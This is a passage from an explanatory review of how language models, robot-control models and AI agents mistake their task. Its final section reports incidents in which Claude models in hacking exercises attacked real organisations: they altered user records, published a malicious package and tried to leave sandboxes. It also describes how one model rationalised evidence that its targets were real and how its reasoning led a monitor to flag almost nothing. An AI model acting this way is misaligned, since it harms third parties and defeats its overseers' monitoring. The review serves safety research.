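| Model | Took in the conditions, without long working | Correct | Took in the conditions, with long working | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
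| Qwen3-32B | 84.2% | 74.3% | 96.3% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.2% | 74.2% | 97.4% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1% | 70.1% | 94.1% | 69.4% |

When they reasoned at length, the two Qwen models took in the conditions more often but got far fewer of those puzzles right. They had apparently read the puzzle correctly and then reasoned their way back to the familiar one, which looks like biased updating. The 80 puzzles cover only ten basic ideas, so a few of those ideas could account for much of the effect.

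Jang and colleagues also told Qwen3-32B that the problems contained no typing errors and that it had to follow them as written. On altered problems from AIME, an American maths competition, its score rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, depending on the wording. It scored 72.8% on the original problems. Cutting its reasoning short raised the score on altered problems more, to 51.5%, but lowered the score on the originals to 28.7%. Long reasoning evidently helps with hard problems, even though it gives the model more opportunity to disregard an unusual condition.

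Other results don't show that extended reasoning is generally harmful. In Yan and colleagues' tests, turning it on changed the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on altered problems by less than 3 points. In PHANTOM RECALL, o3, which reasons at length, did twice as well as GPT-4o, although the models also differ in other ways.

### Recalled answers, recalled methods and guessed slips

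When a model justifies its choice with a fact from the old puzzle, as with the dead lions, it is most likely repeating a remembered answer. The memorisation check supports this explanation for riddles too. But o1 could have got the boat problem wrong without remembering the number 12, because it correctly carried out a calculation meant for a different kind of trip. Recognising a type of problem can lead a model to make this mistake with any numbers, just as a model can recognise a task from examples and ignore labels that contradict it.

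Suspected typing errors also have some effect, since models' answers sometimes mention one. Yan and colleagues had to tell the grading model not to question the answer key, because it otherwise objected to the altered problems. But this is unlikely to be the main cause, because guaranteeing the wording brought only small gains and o1 failed even the explicit version of the two-car puzzle. Fascendini and colleagues consider a broader version of the defence, in which a model reasonably expects a trick because most riddles in its training text had one. They reply that the model still hasn't checked whether this question needs one. That seems right, because a strong expectation can justify a first guess, but the altered wording is usually enough to correct it.

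Asking models to list any suspected mistakes in a question before answering it could further separate these causes. A model that treats the change as a mistake could list it, while one that has overlooked the change would have nothing to list. The list would also help users, who can't tell from a confident answer that the model has replaced their question with another.

### How common the mistake is now

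The newest models in these studies, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, date from early 2026, and they answered without reasoning at length first. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to how often the best models make this mistake at the end of 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% on altered riddles, so even a model of that generation could mostly avoid the mistake.

Models have improved rapidly on a related test, SimpleBench. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes over 200 questions about everyday situations, including trick questions. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%. SimpleBench later listed Claude Fable at 81.9%, against 83.7% for a group of nine people. By September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked only fourth with 82.4%, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page from a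 company that makes a web browser.

SimpleBench doesn't pair its questions with familiar originals, so it can't measure how often a model answers the original instead of the question asked. A model could also score well and still make the mistake described in The Riddle Riddle, because expecting a trick in every strange question could help it on trick questions and hurt it on plain ones.

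## Robot arms that carry out the scene's usual task

A robot arm can also carry out a familiar task instead of the one it was plainly asked to do. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) put three identical white cups in front of a physical arm. Its training for this scene included 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one each for the left and right cups. The arm went for the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when told to pick up the left one, and in 7 of 10 when told to pick up the right one. It successfully picked up the middle cup in all 15 of those trials.

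### How a vision-language-action model is trained

The arm was running π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. Such a model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, and add a second network that produces actions. They then train the combined model on demonstrations, in which a person guides a robot through a task. The model learns to predict the person's next movements from the current images and the instruction. A user can then fine-tune it on a smaller set of demonstrations for a particular robot and set of tasks.

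Images have much more influence on this training than instructions do. Lin, Du and colleagues point out in *LA4VLA* (2026) that one demonstration can contain thousands of image-action pairs but usually has only one instruction. The images also take up 10 to 100 times as many tokens (the units of input the model processes) as the instruction.

The model would still need the instruction if the images left the task open. Often they don't, because people collecting demonstrations tend to repeat one task in each scene. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the problem as an inequality:

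$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side is the mutual information between the instruction $\ell$ and the action $a$, given the images $v$. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the images are known. If ten equally common tasks share a scene, that uncertainty is about 3.3 bits, and the model needs the instruction to choose among them. If every scene has only one task, the uncertainty is zero, and reading the instruction can't improve the model's predictions. The encoders that recognised the data collector ignored rewards for the same reason.

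### How well robots do without instructions

Lian and colleagues trained a model without instructions and tested it on 24 simulated tabletop tasks. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model trained and tested with instructions.

They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark with four parts. Each scene has one task in three of the parts, while ten tasks share a scene in the fourth, LIBERO-Goal. Fang and colleagues ran a related test on LIBERO, using models trained with instructions but removing the instruction at test time. The table gives success rates.

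| Part of LIBERO | Lian and colleagues, with instructions | Lian and colleagues, trained without | OpenVLA-OFT, removed at test | π0.5, removed at test | π0, removed at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 83.2% | 68.2% | 28.0% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 56.6% | 26.8% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 71.6% | 15.6% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.4% |

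The 9.8% on LIBERO-Goal is about what an arm would score by guessing among ten tasks. Lian and colleagues show that a model can do most of these tasks without instructions, but not that an ordinary model ignores the instructions it gets. The last three columns are better evidence that ordinary models do ignore instructions, though an empty instruction may itself disrupt a model that never trained on one, which could explain some of π0's large drop.

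Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal the problem because a model can infer the task from the test scene, as it could in training. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that LIBERO's test tasks repeat the instructions, objects and goals of its training tasks, with barely visible changes in where the objects start. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) built the *RoboFollow* benchmark to avoid this. Each of its training scenes allows several tasks that need different movements, so a model can't tell from the images alone which one to do.

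### Nonsense instructions and missing objects

Zhou and colleagues gave the example of a robot arm instructed to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the arm made nearly the same movements and picked up the dressing. When they removed the bottle instead, the arm grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of alphabet soup in its place, the arm picked up the soup.

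These examples come from one task and don't show how often such errors occur. When the instruction is meaningless, carrying out the usual task isn't clearly wrong, though it would be safer to stop or ask which task the user means. The result with the missing bottle is hard to interpret because the scene and the words "salad dressing" were both associated with the same place in training, so either could have led the arm there.

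An arm is more clearly doing the wrong task when it completes the scene's usual task but the instruction is for a different one. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 such instructions for LIBERO scenes, all of them feasible. π0.5 completed the instructed task in 13.2% of trials and the usual task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. In one group of scenes, removing the usual object doubled the average success rate of three models from 20% to 40%. The models could therefore do some of the instructed tasks, but acted on the usual object instead when it was present.

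### Moving the object and changing the request

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two tests of what determines where the arm goes. In both, they recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows what the arm reached for even if it then dropped the object.

In one test, the requested object swapped places with another object while the instruction stayed the same. Five of the six models closed the gripper at the requested object's original position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. π0.5 went to that position in 121 of 200 episodes and to the object itself in 42. As with the missing bottle, this test doesn't show whether the arm was following the scene or the instruction.

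The other test kept the scene the same but requested a different object in it. Zhang and colleagues chose five scenes in which the requested object was in a different position from the one it had in its own training scene. An arm following the scene would go to the usual object, an arm using a remembered location would go to where the requested object had been in training, and an arm that found the requested object in the image would go to the object itself. The table shows how many episodes ended in each way.

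| Model | Episodes | Scene's usual object | Requested object's old place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly followed the scene, which Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut. This is task misidentification caused by biased updating, because the instruction makes the task clear but has little effect on what the arm does. The three π models mostly showed an instruction shortcut, in which the instruction sends the arm to a location learned in training. They had the right task but an outdated location. In either case, an onlooker would see the arm reach for the wrong object.

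This seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 usually completed the scene's usual task. The results may differ because many of Fang and colleagues' instructions named objects that π0.5 had seen only in the background during fine-tuning, or not at all. With no remembered place to go to, it may have defaulted to the usual task. The layout of LIBERO-Object may also contribute. It places every requested object at one of two positions, so the usual object often stands in the requested object's old place, and an arm that goes there will appear to have chosen the usual task. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by choosing scenes where the usual object stood somewhere else.

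In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 in 381 simulated trials with changed scenes or instructions and labelled what the arm did. It followed the original task's behaviour in 52% of trials and another trained task's behaviour in 15%. It followed the new requirement, at least approximately, in only 27%.

The arm adjusted when the requested object moved by 10 centimetres, so it wasn't just replaying a recorded movement. In nine trials, Chen and colleagues swapped two objects and also shifted them slightly. Each time, the arm went to the wrong object in its shifted position, so it was using the camera to guide its grasp but not to choose which object to grasp.

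### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

π0.5 sometimes reached a moved object, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether it could connect the object's name to the right part of the image. They measured attention, the weights that control how much each token draws on the others. After a wine bottle moved, the share of attention that its name gave to its new position rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, the name's attention to the object was 6.4 times the image average in π0.5 and at most 1.5 times in the four other models they measured.

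π0.5 therefore had information about where the object was, yet the arm mostly went elsewhere. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues masked parts of the network. The instruction can affect the arm's movements by two routes. On the image route, image tokens take in information from the instruction, and the tokens that produce actions then take in information from the image. On the direct route, the action tokens take in information from the instruction itself. A mask blocks one route by setting its attention weights to zero.

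Each version of π0.5 ran for 200 episodes with swapped objects. In two of the five tasks, the moved object was where another object had been during training, so the arm might have gripped it by coincidence. The second column excludes those cases, but the last column includes them.

| Route blocked | First closed on the moved object | First closed at its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
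| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Without the image route, the arm never reached the moved object, so π0.5 was already using the image. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the number of correct reaches, so that route was biasing the arm towards the object's old position. The two routes are not perfectly separated, because each can carry some information from the other.

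Another test suggests that the direct route carries remembered locations. In a scene where the task was to pick up orange juice, Zhang and colleagues kept the correct instruction on the image route but fed the direct route an instruction for another object. In 16 of 50 episodes, the arm went to the place where that other object had stood in training. It never went there when the direct route carried the correct instruction or none.

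With the objects in their usual places, π0.5 reached the right one in 199 of 200 episodes even when the direct route was blocked. The other route relies on memory, but in a familiar scene it leads to the same place as the direct one, so an ordinary test can't reveal that reliance.

### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

Zhang and colleagues turned the two masks into a correction that needs no further training. π0.5 plans a few movements at a time, starting from random noise and refining it in steps. At each step it predicts a velocity $v$, the direction in which to change the plan. The correction repeats the prediction with each route masked to find out how much that route contributes, then uses

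$$\tilde{v} = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d$$

Here $v_g$ is the image route's contribution and $v_d$ is the direct route's contribution. Zhang and colleagues set $a$ to 5 and $b$ to 1, which strengthens the image route and removes the direct one.

On ten tasks with swapped objects, π0.5 reached the right object in 52.6% of episodes, up from 22.0%, and succeeded in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. Its success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the two weights partly on the same tasks. In episodes that shared no task or starting position with those used to choose the weights, π0.5 reached the right object 42.5% of the time, up from 18.2%, and its success rate rose by less, from 13.9% to 28.2%.

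The correction depends on whether the model can find the named object. For the milk, correct reaches rose from 0 to 46 in 50 episodes. For the barbecue sauce, whose name did not draw attention to the right bottle, they did not increase. Distance also matters. In another set of scenes, the correction raised reaching from 24% to 50% for objects more than 30 centimetres from their old place. When Zhang and colleagues replaced $v_g$ with a push towards the object's true position, the figure was 81%, so the model's own signal was often too weak.

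Fang and colleagues had proposed a simpler correction, which compares the movements planned with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. Using a second model trained without instructions for the comparison, the correction raised π0.5's success on their changed requests from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut completions of the usual task from 60.9% to 36.2%. But exaggerating the effect of the whole instruction can also strengthen the arm's tendency to reach for a remembered location. When Zhang and colleagues tested a version without the second model on a can of alphabet soup that had been moved, correct reaches fell from 21 to 5 out of 50. Most of the time, the arm went for the butter that was now in the soup's old place.

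### Strong reactions to instructions inside the model

Wulff and Cangelosi's findings (October 2026) may seem to contradict the claim that these models neglect instructions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, they altered the instructions for 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and measured the effect inside two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both reacted strongly when the instruction was empty and especially when a direction was reversed, such as "left" changed to "right". They reacted much less when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene.

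These findings are compatible with the shortcuts. In an instruction shortcut, the instruction has a strong effect, but it sends the arm to the wrong place. The weak reaction to absent objects also fits an arm that carries on as usual when the requested object is missing. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration and didn't run the robot, so they measured whether a changed instruction affected the model, not whether the model followed it.

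The result for directions is also less certain for π0.5 than for GR00T N1.7. Wulff and Cangelosi mostly used a fast approximation, then checked it on some layers with a slower, exact method. The two methods agreed closely for GR00T N1.7, with a correlation of 0.95, but hardly at all for π0.5, with a correlation of 0.09. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign.

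Even when a model responds to the direction in an instruction, the image can override it. Lin and colleagues trained a different model on short movements such as lowering an object. With the usual images, 98% of its predicted movements went in the instructed direction. With images taken from the opposite movement, only 35% did, which is worse than chance. With no image, the figure was 63%, so the instruction alone provided little guidance. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) traces a similar conflict through the layers of several models. Visual cues that had matched the task in training pushed the early layers towards the shortcut. In some models but not others, later layers brought the action back into line with the instruction.

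### Tests on physical robots

Seeing Is Not Reaching ran its two tests and its masking experiment only in simulation, with one kind of arm, and tried the masking only on π0.5 and π0. But other researchers have observed both kinds of error on physical robots.

In the white-cup trials, a physical arm carried out the scene's usual task. The effect varied in size between scenes. With cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta and the same training imbalance, the arm went for the usual can in only 1 of 20 trials that called for another. The arm also had trouble with task length. After training on putting an apple and then a banana on a tray, it frequently added the banana when the instruction mentioned only the apple.

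A few more demonstrations of the rarer tasks helped. Fang and colleagues tested four of these tasks, two with the cups and two that required putting a cup on a plate or in a basket. Total successes rose from 3 of 40 with no demonstrations of these tasks to 8 with one per task and 22 with two per task. Some of this gain may come from better handling, because a demonstration also teaches the movement.

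Chen and colleagues tested whether a physical UR5e arm relied on remembered locations. They trained two models on 400 demonstrations each, and one model's demonstrations paired the same instruction with different layouts that required different movements. With objects in positions not used in training, that model succeeded in 35 of 40 trials, compared with 3 of 40 for the other. The layouts also have to look different. In an earlier simulation, mirroring scenes from front to back changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

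The two shortcuts therefore call for different training data. A dataset needs several tasks per scene to stop a model from following the scene, and several layouts per instruction to stop it from relying on remembered locations. It can have one without the other. All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share a scene, for example, so a model has to use the instruction but can still learn a fixed place for each object.

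Two other training methods also improved results on physical arms. Lian and colleagues rewarded a model for actions from which the instruction can be inferred, which raised success at picking up four kinds of vegetable from 71 to 97 of 120 trials. Lin and colleagues added training on instructions and movements without images, and average success rose by 45 percentage points to 83.3%. Their comparison model had no robot pretraining, so the gain can't all be due to better use of instructions. Both results are success rates, which don't distinguish an arm that chose the wrong object from one that dropped the right one. Recording where the gripper first closes, as Zhang and colleagues did in simulation, would distinguish these failures on a physical robot.

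## Claude models that treated the real internet as a simulation

In 2026, Anthropic's instructions to several of its Claude models said that they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was false, because a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations. The robot arms, by contrast, had received correct instructions and often failed to follow them.

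Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a test of hacking skill in which the player has to find secret information (the flag) on another machine. Anthropic published the first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, on 30 July 2026. A much longer assessment, published on 9 September, added a fourth incident and withdrew part of the first account.

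| Model | What it took its target to be | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Part of the exercise | Got into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | A real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded and altered user records | It lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Published a malicious software package, then got into a security company's database | The session timed out |
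| Internal research model | Part of a sealed replica of the internet | Got into one company's systems | It recognised the company as real and stopped |

Mythos 5's package was public for an hour or less, and fifteen outside machines installed it in that time. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that check new packages by installing them.

An outside firm, Irregular, built all four exercises. The prompts didn't specify which systems the models could attack, and the models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in released versions. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 runs, after OpenAI reported that its own models had broken out of a test. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious as the four incidents.

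Only Mythos 5 and the internal model described their surroundings as a simulation. The early Opus 4.6 never did, but it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages. It raised the possibility that they belonged to someone unrelated to the exercise in only 1%.

Three of the four models looked beyond their original targets after running into trouble with them. Opus 4.7 had failed to find the flag in about 1,800 actions. The internal model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times before the run ended. None of the three had an achievable task left. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with a working way to quit, the model quit every time within four turns of finding its target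 gone.

### A replica of the whole internet

After losing its target, the internal model reached the internet and used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real. Some results, such as genuine security certificates, suggested that it was, but others looked suspicious, such as replies that seemed too fast. The model concluded that it was inside a complete, sealed copy of the internet.

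Anthropic showed the model's observations from the run, one at a time, to a separate copy of the model, which judged 66% of them to be signs of the real internet. The original model had labelled only 31% that way, with 38% labelled as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. In 75% of replays, the model again concluded that it was in a simulation.

A perfect replica would behave like the real internet, so ordinary browsing can't count against it. It is still unlikely, because hardly anyone would build one for an exercise. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to being in a small simulated network, 0.99% to having a real connection left open by mistake, and 0.01% to being in a complete replica. It then finds thousands of working websites, which rules out the small network. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a real connection rises to 99% and that of a replica to 1%. These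 numbers are invented, but configuration mistakes are surely much more common than copies of the internet. The internal model continued to believe it was in a simulation by assuming that the simulation was far bigger.

The model's belief that it was in a simulation guided its actions. Late in the run, it recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic replayed this moment, the model stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of replays. This rate fell to 0% when Anthropic replaced the company with a fictitious one. It rose to 100% when Anthropic inserted a statement that the environment was real into the model's reasoning, and to 14% when the inserted text was neutral.

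The 5.5% also means that it was lucky the model stopped when it did. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. If its decisions were closely correlated, it might have continued for much longer. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

In another test, the model received only clear evidence that the internet was real. It never attacked the real targets, but it always began looking for simulated ones instead, so it could have again mistaken a real target for a simulated one.

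### A real company that seemed to be in scope

Opus 4.7 made a different error. The fictional company in its exercise had nearly the same name as a real company, whose website the model could reach. The model wrote that the site and its users were real, but assumed the organisers had included them in the exercise.

When Anthropic paused the run at various points and asked, the model said that the company was real in 89% of answers and that it had permission in 75%. Anthropic also asked it to divide its belief among three explanations of what it was attacking. On average, it gave 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to an unrelated real company.

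In replays of key moments, the model questioned who owned the site or who had authorised the attack only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it had no permission.

Anthropic then tested which information would change the model's behaviour. The table shows how often it still interacted with the real site.

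| Added to the transcript | Interacted with the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made no difference, as one would expect, since Opus 4.7 already accepted this. Its mistake was about what it was allowed to do there. Evidence about permission made a large difference, and after the notice, nearly all the remaining contact was limited to reading.

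### Evidence that Mythos 5 explained away

Mythos 5 reached the internet about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900. At action 81, it wrote that a security check on the package registry "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it acknowledged that publishing its package on the real registry would be wrong, then decided that the internet was probably simulated.

According to Anthropic, the model gave two reasons for treating the internet as a simulation. It didn't recognise the authorities that issued the security certificates, and the systems showed a date in 2026. The date is poor evidence because a model's training data always end before anyone uses it, so it should expect to see a later date in real use.

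Mythos 5 spent most of the run trying to open an account with the registry, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic thought a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model assumed they were scripted characters.

To find out whether the model could recognise evidence that the systems were real, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real only three times, about 1% of the time. It had attributed 72% of the evidence to the simulation and ignored the question of whether the other 27% was real.

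Anthropic got the 79% figure by asking the copies a direct question, while the 1% counts remarks the model made unprompted. The copies also lacked the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet access, which gave the model a good reason to expect a simulation at first. Some gap between the figures was therefore reasonable. But the model's belief that it was in a simulation grew stronger as contrary evidence accumulated, when even a strong initial belief should have weakened.

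Anthropic tracked the change by pausing the run at many points and asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems.

| Part of the run | Answers that acknowledged a possible real effect |
|---|---|
| Shortly after committing to publish the package (about action 70) | 88% |
| Until about action 170 | About 60% |
| Actions 250 to 870 | Mostly 5–25% |
| Actions 870 to 1,690, including publication | Near zero |
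| After action 1,690 | About 40%, then about 30% |

The software replaced the long record of the run with a shorter summary at about actions 870 and 1,690. The model's answers then changed even though the network hadn't, so the answers depended heavily on how the record presented the situation.

The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary answers and 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note. It acknowledged harm slightly less often just after a dangerous action (13%) than after a harmless one (17%), but that difference is too small to mean much. The wording of a question could also change the answer, so any single percentage from this method is unreliable.

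When the model admitted some possibility of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% without any new evidence.

### What changed its behaviour

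Anthropic next rewound the run to two early points and added signs that the internet was either real or simulated. At action 67, just before the model committed to its plan, it said the target might be real in about 88% of replays with signs of a real internet, up from about 11%. But it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of those replays, much the same as with no added signs or with signs of a simulation. At action 58, it took such actions in 74% to 89% of replays, with no clear effect from the added signs.

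When Anthropic added a single line stating that the host was on the public internet and not an imitation, the model never continued with its original way of publishing the package. In 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

Reminding the model to interact only with systems named in its task also worked. The table shows how often the model stopped after this reminder.

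| Turns between the reminder and the action | Stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder contained no information about whether the internet was real, so it could stop the model without correcting its belief. It lost more than half its effect after the model had acted for three turns. Anthropic suspects that the model's momentum also contributed to its biased reading of evidence, and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and internal-model incidents.

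These results support a recommendation in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) to tell a model that it should not access the internet, rather than that it has no access. The instruction still applies if the test is misconfigured, whereas a false claim about the environment gives the model a reason to misread what it finds. But because the effect of a reminder fades so quickly, an instruction at the start of a run lasting many hours is unlikely to be enough.

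The replays also have limits. They started partway through a run, so the model may have continued a harmful pattern already in its record. In the longer replays, another model simulated the network's responses. Language models graded most of the results, and Anthropic couldn't check them all by hand. For these reasons, Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the individual rates.

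Anthropic also examined Mythos 5 with a tool that translates a network's internal activity into sentences. The model wrote that its environment was simulated for 234 actions, and for 44 of these the tool described its internal activity as representing something real. This could be a sign that the model had doubts it didn't write down, but the tool's descriptions can be false, and Anthropic considers the result only weak evidence.

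### When a stated belief doesn't guide action

An agent misidentifies its task only if it acts on its mistake, so the test is whether it would behave differently if its account of the situation changed. By this test, the internal model misidentified its setting, because it always stopped once its reasoning stated that the environment was real. Opus 4.7 misidentified the scope of its task, because information about permission changed what it did.

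Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It became much more willing to say that its target might be real, but behaved no differently. One explanation is that it did believe it was in a simulation but would stop only if it was almost certain the target was real, which would make it reckless as well as mistaken. It put the chance of a real target at 5%, or odds of 19 to 1 in favour of a simulation, so continuing would have made sense only if attacking a real target were less than 19 times as bad as missing the flag. The flag was worth very little, so a 5% chance was a reason to stop, even if that estimate was honest.

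Another explanation is that the model made the claim about a simulation because the claim let it continue. Its retreat from 5% to 1–2% fits this explanation, since nothing had changed except that it had to justify itself. But a model that didn't care at all whether its targets were real would have ignored the explicit line too. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

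Both explanations could be partly true. Either way, the false belief can't explain the whole attack, because the model often continued after acknowledging that its target might be real. The term "biased updating" describes the model's poor use of evidence but not its willingness to risk attacking a real target.

Models also act against their own warnings when they haven't misread the situation. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models ordinary instructions in scenes with a hidden danger, such as putting down a knife when the only free space was a child's toy box. In some settings the model only had to give advice, while in others it controlled a simulated robot arm. In 73% of the episodes with an unsafe action, the model had flagged the danger beforehand.

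A model's stated belief can affect others even if it doesn't guide the model's actions. An automated monitor that Anthropic uses to review transcripts flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results.

### From an honest mistake to biased reasoning

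In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which would be a failure to give the models the right values and goals. The models had been wrong about their environment, "arguably reasonably", after Anthropic told them there was no internet access. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a target that looks real may still be simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the internal model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

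Critics outside the company replied that a model's written reasoning is poor evidence of what drives it, and that current models often adopt whatever belief lets them finish a task. They pointed out that the internal model had scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it stopped. It had also done a different exercise from the other two, so its stopping didn't show that newer models were safer. One critic suggested inserting a thought that the environment was real and checking whether the attack stopped. Anthropic later ran a similar test. Others viewed the July account more favourably and thought a confused model would be easier to fix than one that knowingly attacks real people.

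By the end of August, Anthropic was describing two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It still thought that the false statement about internet access had contributed to the behaviour. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what the models wrote. It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and considered Mythos 5 the worst case. It also said that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

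The September account fits the evidence better, particularly for Mythos 5. The July account is still partly right, because the attacks couldn't have reached anyone if the exercises had been sealed off. The July account also fits the internal model better than it fits Mythos 5, though the internal model's reading of its evidence was biased too.

A separate incident makes it harder to blame the misconfiguration alone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code to GitHub,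 a site where programmers share their work.

Independent findings on the four incidents are still missing. Irregular said in July that its investigation was continuing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate with wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, but doesn't appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's August risk report and didn't investigate the incidents.

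### Newer models in simulated versions of the exercises

To compare models more fairly, Anthropic built simulated versions of the situations. In one, a hacking exercise had no solution within its permitted scope. In another, the model couldn't finish a task without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the isolated area it was supposed to work in. The table shows how often each model took a severely harmful action in the first and tried to leave its sandbox in the second.

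| Model | Severely harmful action | Tried to leave its sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. But they did no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 on the hacking exercise, so the improvement mostly reflects Mythos 5's unusually bad results. The rates of misbehaviour are probably higher than they would be in a fixed exercise, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke it.

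Every model that caused severe harm in the exercise wrote that something about its situation was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but thought the people were bots or actors. The exercise was in fact a simulation, so it can't measure how often Mythos 5 would make the same claim about the real internet.

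Replaying the original incidents partly avoids that problem, since most of the record came from real systems. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back only 23% of the time, compared with 100% for Opus 5 and about 85% for Mythos 5.1. At a similar point in the internal model's run, Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% of the time, but Opus 5 almost never did. However, these replays lasted only one turn, and a model may behave differently when it continues another model's work.

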